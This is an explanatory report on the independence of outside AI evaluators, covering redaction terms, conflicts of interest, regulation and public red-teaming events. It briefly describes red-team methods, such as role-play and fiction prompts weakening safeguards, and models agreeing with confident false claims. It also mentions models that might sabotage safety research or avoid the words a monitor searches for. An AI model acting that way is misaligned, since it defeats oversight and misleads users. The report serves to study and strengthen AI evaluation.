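Brundage and colleagues want to make several of these safeguards compulsory for audits of frontier AI. At present, companies usually negotiate a separate contract with each evaluator, and the public rarely sees the terms.

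### Payment and other kinds of dependence

Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work as an embedded evaluator. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture also earns money by helping other businesses adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude could hurt its own sales. Accenture is large enough not to need Anthropic's fees to survive, but the team that does the evaluating may depend on the contract much more.

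Anthropic thinks governments or a fund with several contributors should eventually replace direct payment, but neither source of money exists yet. AI companies might contribute to the fund in proportion to their revenue, with a separate board choosing and paying the evaluators. A company that disliked a report then couldn't punish the evaluators by cancelling their contract, although the companies together could still let the fund shrink.

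METR says it takes no money from frontier developers. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), it accepted only free tokens for its November assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up, and used them mostly to analyse data. Evaluators that companies don't pay still depend on them for access, and METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its own access in future.

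An evaluator can also depend on a company for evidence. METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release under an unpaid agreement. It relied mainly on what Anthropic told it, including the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, and had 10 business days to run a few tests of its own. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. METR appears to meet the financial part of that standard, but an evaluator who works on a company's laptops, in its offices and from its records cannot fully meet the operational part.

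The prospect of a takeover also creates a conflict of interest. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire, one of its four embedded assessors, for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire declined. Mowshowitz takes the refusal as a sign of Goodfire's motives. The refusal counts in the firm's favour, but disclosure rules should cover takeover approaches as well as fees.

### Selection and scope

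OpenAI and Anthropic each picked their own assessors. A company that can do this will be tempted to pick a lenient one, and evaluators who know this have a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues recommend standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. If every auditor has the same rights to inspect and publish, a company can't replace a strict one with a rival who accepts a weaker contract. It can still choose an auditor with a reputation for leniency, unless somebody else makes the choice.

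Invited evaluators can still criticize the company that invited them. In May 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's evidence on automated research, an original and a version that allowed for Anthropic's planned corrections. It advised readers to use the original, so the faults stayed on record.

Control over scope is harder to notice, because a question nobody investigates produces no finding to suppress. METR's November assessment was supposed to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making its models more capable. Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. The public knows this only because METR disclosed it. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information, Brinsa reports, although the access it gave exceeded METR's expectations.

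A better contract would set the main subjects of the evaluation at the start and require the company to explain any later change. It should also let auditors respond to problems nobody expected. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to define their own measures and adjust the scope as problems emerge, so that they do more than validate methods the company has picked.

### Staff ties and effective altruism

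Evaluators and developers hire from the same small group of people. During the November assessment, one member of METR's team had been in talks with Anthropic about a job and declined an offer. METR disclosed this and had that person's work reviewed by a colleague who didn't have the conflict.

A cooling-off period would go further by making people wait before they move between a company and a job evaluating it. Brundage and colleagues want it to apply in both directions. An evaluator who hopes to join a company may be lenient, while someone who has just left one may be loyal to old colleagues, resent them or still own shares. Waiting is a bigger drawback in AI than in most fields, because much of a person's knowledge can go out of date in a year away from a frontier company. AI companies and safety officials also defend some movement of staff, arguing that people from frontier companies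 are well suited to evaluating models.

Curi reported in September 2026 that some White House officials and AI executives considered the existing safety groups too close to the leading companies. Critics had also singled out some evaluators, including people at METR, for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good and has long worried about catastrophe from AI. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. A METR spokesperson said Christiano joined after the investigation had ended. That is a fair reply to the charge that he held the seat during the investigation, but a rule covering talks about future posts as well as current ones would address such doubts more completely.

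Evaluators with friends at a company might understate the danger from its models, while those close to effective altruism, a movement that fears catastrophe, might overstate it. METR's reports don't fit either pattern well. In its October review, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from misaligned models was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, not to Anthropic's safeguards.

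Evaluators' shared beliefs probably affect their choice of risks to study more than the scores a computer calculates. These beliefs matter most when evaluators ask the public to trust a judgement based on evidence that nobody else can see. Bringing in evaluators with different backgrounds would help, and would lose less expertise than excluding everyone connected to the movement. Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese developers review one another's models, but rivals have an incentive to find fault with each other's work and learn each other's secrets.

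### Four sets of publication terms

Between 15 October and 5 November 2026, METR and Anthropic announced or published work under three different sets of terms. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026) explains that the most generous set, for METR's embedded staff, belongs to the highest of three stages Anthropic has defined. At the first stage, Anthropic decides what evaluators see and must approve what they publish. At the second, they can publish without approval. The third adds employee-like access but no further publishing rights. Anthropic's other partners are all at an earlier stage than METR.

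| Work | What the company can do | What the evaluator can do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment claims, October 2026 | Veto publication or redact any part | Disclose these powers and whether Anthropic used them to redact |
| METR's two reports on automated research at Anthropic, November 2026 | Redact any non-public information | Disclose that redactions occurred and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material |
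| METR's embedded staff at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Require redactions in predefined categories and decide what belongs in them, but not veto publication | Say whether a redaction was justified, without revealing its content, and describe the access received |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced November 2026 | Request redaction of confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable; decline to attest to what employees said | Explain how redactions and refused attestations limit its conclusions |

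Letting companies veto publication can mislead the public even if every published review is accurate. Suppose ten companies each commission a review, and five of the reviews are critical. If the companies block four of the critical ones, the public sees five favourable reviews and one critical one, and will think too well of the industry. Disclosing the veto in the published reviews doesn't reveal how many reviews companies blocked.

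In practice, the veto affected METR's work less than the narrower power did. Jurkovic and colleagues report that Anthropic redacted nothing from their October review. In November, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. The likely reason is that the November team had seen far more than the internal risk report on which the October review was based, so it had better evidence and Anthropic had more to remove.

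The terms for embedded staff should prevent some of this. Anthropic says it may redact, for example, customer data, legally privileged material, information about how it builds its models' internal structure, and text that reproduces confidential intellectual property. Estimates of algorithmic progress, which it withheld in November, don't clearly belong in any of these categories. But Anthropic has the final say on what belongs, so the effect of the terms depends largely on how it uses that power. Сизов quotes the company as saying METR is free to criticise its redactions in public.

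An unusual rule in Apollo's terms bars it from publishing information from discussions with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitoring system was off for two weeks. Apollo can publish this if it finds the gap in the system's logs. If there are no logs, it needs OpenAI's attestation. If OpenAI refuses, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

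The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and from employees who misunderstand something outside their own work. But it works badly for subjects that leave few records, such as whether staff feel able to object to a release, because OpenAI can keep details out of the report by declining to confirm them. Examining such subjects is a major reason for putting evaluators inside a company.

Other agreements have let companies edit an evaluator's text, or only control which evidence it may disclose. METR drafted its summary of the Mythos 5.1 evaluation for Anthropic's system card, Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR approved the final version. For a report covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which non-public evidence METR could disclose but had no editorial control, according to Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. The second arrangement is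 safer for readers, because a company that can edit the text can soften a conclusion without removing any facts.

### A conclusion without its evidence

METR's conclusion that progress had roughly doubled stayed in the November assessment after most of the best evidence for it had gone. The main benchmark estimate of 1.9 is weak support by itself, because other assumptions changed the result greatly. METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. A reader with only the benchmark analysis could reasonably argue for almost no acceleration or for nearly a threefold one.

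METR's team had also seen important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic redacted this material but not the overall conclusion.

If METR had been unable to mention the redactions, readers would probably have assumed that the conclusion of "about two" came from the benchmark figure of 1.9. A critic who found a serious flaw in the benchmark might then have thought she had refuted the whole assessment.

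She can learn from METR's disclosure that there was other evidence, roughly what kind it was, and that METR considered much of it more informative than what it could publish. She also learns that Anthropic made the redactions and what reason it gave. She still can't tell whether the hidden evidence pointed to 1.5 or 2.5, or whether she would interpret it as METR did. It makes sense for her to treat the conclusion as the testimony of an expert who has seen the records, which is worth something even though she can't check it herself. METR admitted that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal" (quoted in Brinsa).

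Companies also redact their own reports, and an evaluator who reads both versions can tell the public whether the missing parts matter. According to 春夏冬, the private version of Anthropic's August risk report contained examples of worrying behaviour by its models and of how its monitoring responded. After reading them, the October reviewers thought that two ways models might sabotage safety research were riskier, and the monitoring weaker, than the public version suggested. They recommended that Anthropic publish four of the redacted items.

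Some redactions don't materially change what readers can learn from a report. METR (2025) judged the cuts to an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage "justified on balance". METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* includes a short statement that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies withheld nothing important to the conclusions. Readers need such a statement even when there is little to disclose, because otherwise they can't distinguish a complete report from one with undisclosed cuts.

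### The companies' case for secrecy

Anthropic's reason for the November redactions, that the details could help other developers speed up, can be defended on safety grounds as well as commercial ones. If faster AI development makes an accident more likely, publishing a method that speeds it up could make everyone less safe.

A company's trade secrets may also affect whether it looks responsible. The rate at which Anthropic's research is accelerating is both a trade secret and evidence of whether the company has crossed its own warning threshold. An outsider who sees only a redaction can't tell whether the company was protecting a trade secret or its reputation.

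More than one qualified person could read the full version of a report. Brundage and colleagues suggest giving unredacted audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while the public gets a summary. Anthropic says it eventually wants several evaluators with METR's level of access, each publishing its own analysis. Readers would have more reason to trust a result if two teams interpreted the same hidden evidence independently and agreed. If the teams disagreed, readers would at least know the evidence was open to dispute.

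Every additional reader increases the risk of a leak, so Anthropic limits what its evaluators see and whom they can tell. It normally withholds the structure of its models, reasoning that a leak would be damaging and that this information seldom matters for assessing risk, but it can approve exceptions. METR's embedded staff work under an enforceable contract that separates them from the rest of METR. These limits on who sees the evidence are reasonable, and none of them requires a veto over the evaluators' conclusions.

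### Government evaluators

A government institute doesn't need a developer's fees, but it depends on politicians for its budget and leadership. The US testing centre, formerly CAISI, is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November 2026, the Associated Press reported that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about its independence. PBS News carried the story as *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety* (2026), which describes the centre as an independent division of the Commerce Department.

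An informal reporting line creates opportunities to delay a test result or steer staff away from a subject, though it doesn't prove that anyone changed a result. A government may want good results for an industry it is promoting, or bad results for a company it has quarrelled with. Informal instructions are particularly hard to check because they may leave no record for Congress or an inspector to examine.

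Cooling-off periods and pooled funding do little to protect government testers from pressure from their superiors. A law setting out who may give the testers instructions would help more, as would publishing methods and results on a timetable that political officials can't change. Parallel tests by another country's institute would also help, since an American official has no authority over British testers. Where companies give access voluntarily, a government institute depends on being invited back, as METR does.

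Brundage and colleagues want private auditors partly so that the public doesn't have to rely entirely on governments for expertise and speed. They also say the auditors must be free from political as well as commercial influence.

### Lessons from financial auditing

In financial auditing, companies normally pay their own auditors. The collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001 showed the danger of this arrangement. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. If Arthur Andersen had challenged Enron's managers, it would have risked losing both fees.

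Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. The Act left companies paying for their own audits but took the choice of auditor away from managers and gave it to a committee of independent directors. It barred auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, required the partners in charge to rotate, and made members of an audit team wait a year before taking certain senior jobs at the client. It also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to set auditing standards, inspect auditors' work and punish bad audits. The board's money comes mainly from a levy on public companies and brokers. The Securities and Exchange Commission, a government regulator, approves the board's rules.

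Stronger evidence about payment comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat. In 2013, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan published the results of a two-year experiment there. Under the usual system, factories chose and paid their auditors, who systematically reported pollution just below the legal limit when the true level was typically higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

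The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much pooled payment would achieve alone. It also involved a measurement that a second inspector could repeat, whereas a judgement about whether a model is likely to deceive its developer would be much harder to recheck. Even so, it suggests that AI companies should neither choose their evaluators nor pay them directly. Like Andersen, Accenture has more than an evaluation fee at stake, though its position differs because it is a customer of Anthropic as well as its contractor.

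### Accreditation and an auditor of auditors

Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme to decide who is qualified to audit AI. It would have different tiers and endorsements for specialities, so a firm might qualify to assess cybersecurity but not biological risks. A separate body modelled on the PCAOB would hold auditors to account and could revoke their accreditation. The government would have the final say on this body's standards, but the body would be a non-profit so that it could move at the pace of the private sector. Brundage and colleagues also want companies, philanthropists, investors and insurers to fund public assessments of how good existing audits and auditors are.

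An inspector needs a standard to judge an audit against. Accountants had built up detailed rules over decades before the PCAOB existed, but embedded evaluation still has none, as Anthropic acknowledges. If a new body wrote detailed rules too early, auditors might follow an outdated checklist and miss new risks. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that danger. They also have some interest in the outcome, because they include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could all seek accreditation.

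Inspectors would also need to see the evidence behind an audit, including whatever the company had redacted. Under Anthropic's current terms, even METR's other employees can't see what its embedded team sees, so a future contract would have to make an exception for the inspectors. An overseer may also hesitate to disqualify a firm when few others could do the work. Andersen's collapse left four large accounting firms to audit most of the world's biggest companies, and frontier AI already has few experienced evaluators.

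Anthropic aims to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators by 15 December 2026, according to EconoTimes. The proposal is meant to cover the evaluators' funding, access and independence.

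## Laws and agreements that call for outside evaluation

Most outside evaluations of frontier models have happened because a company agreed to them. Governments have begun to include such evaluations in laws and agreements, but only some are enforceable. Some of these laws and agreements call for a company to have outsiders test its model, while others only require it to disclose whether outsiders did. For example, a company that discloses that no outsider tested its new model may still comply with California law.

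| Instrument | Who it covers | Outside testing | What the public sees | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Not required, but the EU's AI Office can test a model itself | No results of outside tests | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| EU Code of Practice | Companies that sign it | Required, with two exemptions | A summary, where needed to assess or reduce risk | None of its own |
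| California's SB 53 | Large frontier developers | Disclosure only | How far third parties were involved | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, from January 2027 | Disclosure only | Much the same as in California | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
| White House Accord | Six companies | Promised | No commitment to publish | None |

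### The EU AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in the European Union, wherever the company is based. Its strictest duties for these models apply to those with systemic risk, which could cause serious harm across the EU. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations, and the European Commission can add others. Providers must evaluate these models, try to make them fail, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to enforce them began a year later. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

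The Act does not require providers to use outside evaluators, and its preamble accepts either internal or independent testing. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, does call for outside evaluators. The experts who led the drafting of its safety chapter describe the Code as "a voluntary tool" for complying with the Act, in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Companies that sign the Code can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Those that don't, such as Meta, have the same legal duties but must show compliance another way. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects developers to test their models.

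The Code requires a company to have qualified independent evaluators test its model for systemic risks, in addition to running its own tests. It names four such risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Evaluators need expertise in the risk they test for and experience testing models, and they must follow security and confidentiality rules.

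The Code has two exemptions from outside testing. A company can skip it for a risk if its model is "similarly safe" to one already shown to be acceptable. The encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* explains that this judgement depends partly on comparable benchmark scores. The exemption spares companies a full evaluation for every minor update, but benchmarks can miss a change in how a model behaves. The other exemption applies when a company searches early for a qualified evaluator, for instance through a public call lasting 20 working days, and can't appoint one. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The Code's first draft was simpler and asked for "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" by the AI Office and suitable third parties, The Decoder reported.

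Evaluators must get access appropriate to the risk and the method of testing. The Future of Life Institute (2025) lists the Code's examples, which include the model's activations and gradients, its chain of thought, and the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code also indicates that 20 working days is enough for most evaluations. But these are examples, so a company can argue that a particular test needs much less. Charnock and colleagues' proposed access levels are an attempt to settle such arguments in advance.

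Signatories agree to continue outside scrutiny after release by giving a suitable number of independent evaluators free access to the released model and to the version with the fewest safeguards, unless the "similarly safe" exemption applies. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test in good faith and follow disclosure rules. This promise is the kind of safe harbor researchers asked for in 2024, but it protects only the evaluators a company accepts.

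The company describes its tests in a Model Report, which it must send to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that the report is due before the model's release and covers external evaluations. If there were none, the company must explain which exemption it used. The public may see only a summary, without commercially sensitive material.

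The AI Office can also evaluate a model itself, even if the provider never signed the Code. It can do this to check compliance when the provider's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the EU's scientific panel. It may appoint independent experts and demand access through the model's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. A provider that refuses can be fined. This is the strongest outside evaluation power in any of these instruments, because the company chooses neither the evaluator nor the questions. But this power to investigate doesn't guarantee that anyone tests each model before release.

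### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties fall on "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use third parties to assess those risks and the measures against them. When they release a new or substantially changed frontier model, they must also publish a report summarising their risk assessments and the extent of third-party evaluators' involvement.

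The law sets no qualifications for those evaluators and no minimum level of access. Reporting that they were not involved at all would satisfy it. An earlier version of the bill would have required annual independent audits starting in 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

The disclosure rule is still useful. Customers and reporters can compare developers, and a company that discloses no outside testing may have to explain why. The state's attorney general can also seek a penalty if a large developer breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about catastrophic risk. A company that writes "independent experts will test every major model" into its framework therefore turns a voluntary promise into an enforceable one, which unfortunately also gives it a reason to use vaguer wording.

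New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and amendments in 2026 brought it close to California's law. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish a similar framework and reports, including on the role of third-party evaluators. They will also have to report serious safety incidents within 72 hours, while California normally allows 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. Neither state requires an outside test before release.

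The federal government could also oppose both laws. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the Trump administration has used executive orders to try to override or penalise state AI laws that it considers burdensome.

### Independent verification organisations

Some legislators have tried to encourage outside evaluation without writing the technical rules themselves. In their model, a state approves private bodies, often called independent verification organisations, and developers choose whether to seek a certificate from one. California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let the attorney general approve such bodies. The original version would have given certified developers a defence against some lawsuits over injury or property damage. The bill stalled in committee that year.

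A specialist body can update its tests much faster than a legislature can amend a law, and the legal protection gives companies a reason to take part. But the protection also makes a lenient certificate valuable, and a body that depends on certification fees has a reason to sell one. A person injured by a certified system could then find it harder to win compensation because of a weak test she knew nothing about.

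A state could reduce this danger by revoking the approval of lax verifiers and limiting the legal protection to the risks that verifiers examined. Kalkar and colleagues advise lawmakers to set the criteria, which would also help, since a verifier that can choose its own criteria can choose easy ones. Even then, the state would need staff who can recognise a bad evaluation, which is part of the work it had hoped to delegate.

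### The White House Accord and the June order

At the federal level, the United States relies on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new term for AI. As Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

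1. Controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the others and makes sure problems are fixed.

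The Accord created no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarised the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

The Accord gave no dates, but the companies agreed on some when they met the administration's AI task force on 3 December. SpaceX was by then listed in place of xAI. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House statement, and *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) gives the timetable.

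| Date | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a plan for technical controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards for the controls, and "aim" to convene independent directors to check that the company is keeping to the Accord |

A company can meet the auditor deadline by signing a contract, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. They are also due to be hired a month before the minimum standards exist, so they may at first have little to audit against. One advantage of hiring them first is that they could comment on the draft standards, but an auditor who helps write the standards would then be checking her own work.

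A separate executive order from June 2026, the White House's *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns government testing. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified set of tests to decide which models have advanced enough cyber capabilities to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. Under the order, these provisions cannot be read as creating a compulsory licence. The designation depends on cyber capabilities, so a model that was dangerous only in biology would not qualify.

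Companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Microsoft had already voluntarily submitted models to the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to the law firm Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*. The trade publication TechTarget questions how voluntary testing will be for companies that want government contracts. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, so it was unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could also share them with foreign governments. If companies can't, the arrangement could hinder testing by UK AISI.

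### Four objections to these rules

The most common complaint about the Accord is that it doesn't define its terms. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that it leaves open who is qualified to assess a model, what independence requires and how to handle conflicts of interest. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells such assessments and could gain from stricter qualifications. But the gap is real, and it predates the Accord. O'Brien and Miller reported that when AI companies promised the White House independent security testing in 2023, their commitments didn't specify who would do the auditing.

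Companies can already name their auditors, publish the scope of the work and disclose any other business between them. Defenders of a loose agreement can argue that nobody yet knows the best way to audit a frontier model, and that the signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. Those are reasons not to prescribe particular tests, but they don't justify withholding this information.

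A shortage of auditors is harder to fix quickly. The December timetable gave six of the world's largest AI developers four weeks to hire one auditor each. METR already works inside two of these companies, but it takes no money from developers, so it is unclear whether it would count as a "hired" auditor. Steady demand should attract more firms and lead more people to train as auditors. Large assessment firms could supply staff who know how to check internal controls, but they would still need people who understand models. Desai herself says that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess every part of an AI system. The EU's exemption for companies that can't find an evaluator is sensible during a shortage, but the AI Office should become stricter about it as the field grows.

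Critics also fear checkbox compliance, in which a company satisfies the wording of a rule without becoming any safer. The Accord is vulnerable to this because its auditor assesses whether the company's own controls are working. If a company's only control were a weekly search of its models' activity for ten suspicious words, an auditor could truthfully report that the search ran every week and that staff read every result. The company would pass, even though a model that avoided those words would go unnoticed.

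Minimum standards would help if they required auditors to judge whether the controls are adequate, for instance by attacking them. Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), a commentary by another auditor with an interest in the market, argues that rules also keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. That is plausible, since a buyer who only wants a certificate will choose the cheapest auditor. Still, even a routine audit creates records that a regulator or court can later use to show what the company knew.

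Finally, Desai warns that if assessments become too expensive for smaller developers, they will leave gaps across the market. The laws described here place a modest burden on small firms. California and New York reserve their main duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The EU's threshold depends on computing power and can cover smaller companies, but the Code lets them ask the AI Office for support. METR (2025) has also put a template for a company safety framework in the public domain, which saves companies some of the drafting.

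The thresholds can also miss dangerous models. A small company could build one, and more efficient training could produce dangerous capabilities with less computing power than a fixed limit. The EU can apply its rules to a model below its threshold by designating it. In California, the legislature would have to change the definition, although a state department must recommend updates every year.

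### One model release under both sets of rules

Suppose a Californian company with revenue of $2 billion trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ calculations. It has signed the EU Code and made the same promises as the Accord's signatories. It plans to release the model in Europe and the United States on 1 April 2027.

The company must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross the EU threshold, which probably happens during training. In January it looks for outside evaluators. It finds specialists in cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control, but nobody qualified to test for manipulation answers its public call. It can use the second exemption for that risk if it treats the missing test as a source of uncertainty.

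In February the company voluntarily offers the model to the US government. The outside evaluators begin at about the same time and have 20 working days. The cyber team finds a way past the safeguards. The company improves its filters, and the team needs several more days to attack them again. The team cannot block the release. The company decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable and must justify its decision to the AI Office.

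By 1 April the company has sent the AI Office its Model Report, with the evaluators' reports and an explanation of why no outside party tested for manipulation. For California and New York, it discloses in a published report how far third parties were involved. Under the Accord, its external auditor assesses whether the company's controls are working and gives the board committee a report that the public may never see.

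If the company fell behind schedule and cancelled all the outside tests, it could still release the model in the United States. Its reports there would be accurate if they stated that no third party was involved. California could seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if the company's own framework had promised such tests. Breaking the Accord would carry no legal penalty.

In Europe, neither exemption would cover a company that had run out of time. The AI Office could demand more information or test the model itself. It could not fine the company for breaking the Code alone, but if it found that the company's own evaluations also did not meet the Act's requirements, the fine could reach 3% of turnover, or $60 million.

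## Members of the public as testers

Members of the public can produce evidence about AI systems without a company's invitation or a regulator's authority. They attack models at organised events, vote on answers from unnamed models, and write tests on subjects they know well, though the resulting numbers are easy to misread. Many know things that developers and specialist evaluators don't, such as how a Thai idiom can demean women or what a Sri Lankan voter needs to ask before an election.

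### Public red teaming in the United States

In public red teaming, organisers recruit people from outside the AI companies and give them a set time to make models fail. The companies agree to the attacks in advance, so participants don't need the safe harbor that independent researchers have asked for.

The first large event took place in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Mislove (2023), in *Red-Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks*, described it for the White House as the first public event of its kind. AI Village, SeedAI and the non-profit Humane Intelligence organised it. According to Business Wire's *More Than 2,200 Participants Exchange More Than 165,000 Messages*, 2,244 people tested models from eight developers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that each contestant had 50 minutes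 and a list of 21 tasks. The winners received a graphics card.

OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024) reproduces the organisers' summary of the results. The most successful attacks looked much like ordinary use. Models' safeguards weakened when a contestant asked for fiction or role play, and models often agreed with false statements from someone who sounded sure of the subject. A user who innocently mentions their own beliefs may therefore get them confirmed by accident. More reassuringly, when contestants were aggressive, the models mostly matched their tone without making them more extreme, and sometimes calmed things down.

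The organisers couldn't say which company had the safest model, because the data did not identify the developer behind each answer. The entries also differed in kind, since some developers supplied research models with little safety training and others supplied complete systems with extra filters. The number of successful attacks doesn't indicate how often the models fail in normal use, because contestants were trying to make them fail.

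For the 2024 event, the organisers changed the task to writing reports on flaws in an open model, and a panel judged the reports. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) describes the event as less flashy and more procedural than the first. CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, by one of the winners, explains that the aim was to find major flaws, not one-off tricks. A single bad answer may be a fluke, and a developer can do more with evidence that a model fails on a whole class of requests.

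In autumn 2024, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) let any US resident aged 18 or over enrol online for red teaming, as part of its pilot of ARIA, a programme for assessing the risks and impacts of AI. Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues (2025) report in *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* that 457 people enrolled. Several of them work for Humane Intelligence, which ran the exercise with NIST. The testers tried to cause harmless failures that stood in for serious ones.

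| Application | Failure testers tried to cause | What it stood in for |
|---|---|---|
| Television guide | Revealing the plot of a series | Leaks of private or dangerous information |
| Meal planner | Suggesting food that breaks the user's dietary rules | Harm from personalisation, such as bias |
| Travel planner | Inventing places or impossible routes | Confident false statements |

Using television spoilers as stand-ins for dangerous information lets amateurs take part without producing anything dangerous, and most people can recognise a spoiler. But developers train models specifically to withhold dangerous information, so an application that gives away the end of a series may still withhold a recipe for a weapon. NIST also counted it as a failure when an application withheld information it was supposed to give, because otherwise an application could have earned a perfect score by refusing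 everything.

Red teaming was one of three kinds of test in the pilot. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications, which also went through a test with fixed prompts and a field test in which people used them normally. Seven annotators then marked 508 conversations. Even when the subject was spoilers or recipes, they often found it hard to tell whether an application had broken its rules. NIST (2025) recorded 185 answers of "yes", 445 of "no" and 111 of "unable to determine". In a separate set of judgements, which NIST had calibrated to make the marking consistent, violations made up 49 of 267 (18%), compared with 29% of the "yes" and "no" answers in the uncalibrated set.

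NIST combined the annotators' marks with the testers' own opinions into a risk score out of 10. One meal planner scored 6.3 on the fixed prompts, 3.4 under attack and 2.8 in normal use. The worst score came from the fixed test, which had only eight prompts. In the field test of a travel planner, users' answers gave a lower risk score (1.7) than annotators' marks (3.1), perhaps because somebody planning a trip can't easily spot an invented landmark. NIST warns against comparing these applications, since each did a different task.

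The organisers then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a follow-up at a security conference in October 2024, where two teams attacked office software that used AI. They found 139 new ways to make the systems fail, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, but the full findings were never published, reportedly for political reasons. Like paid evaluators, volunteers can lose control over publication, and they usually have no contract that lets them disclose what was withheld.

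### Singapore's multicultural tests

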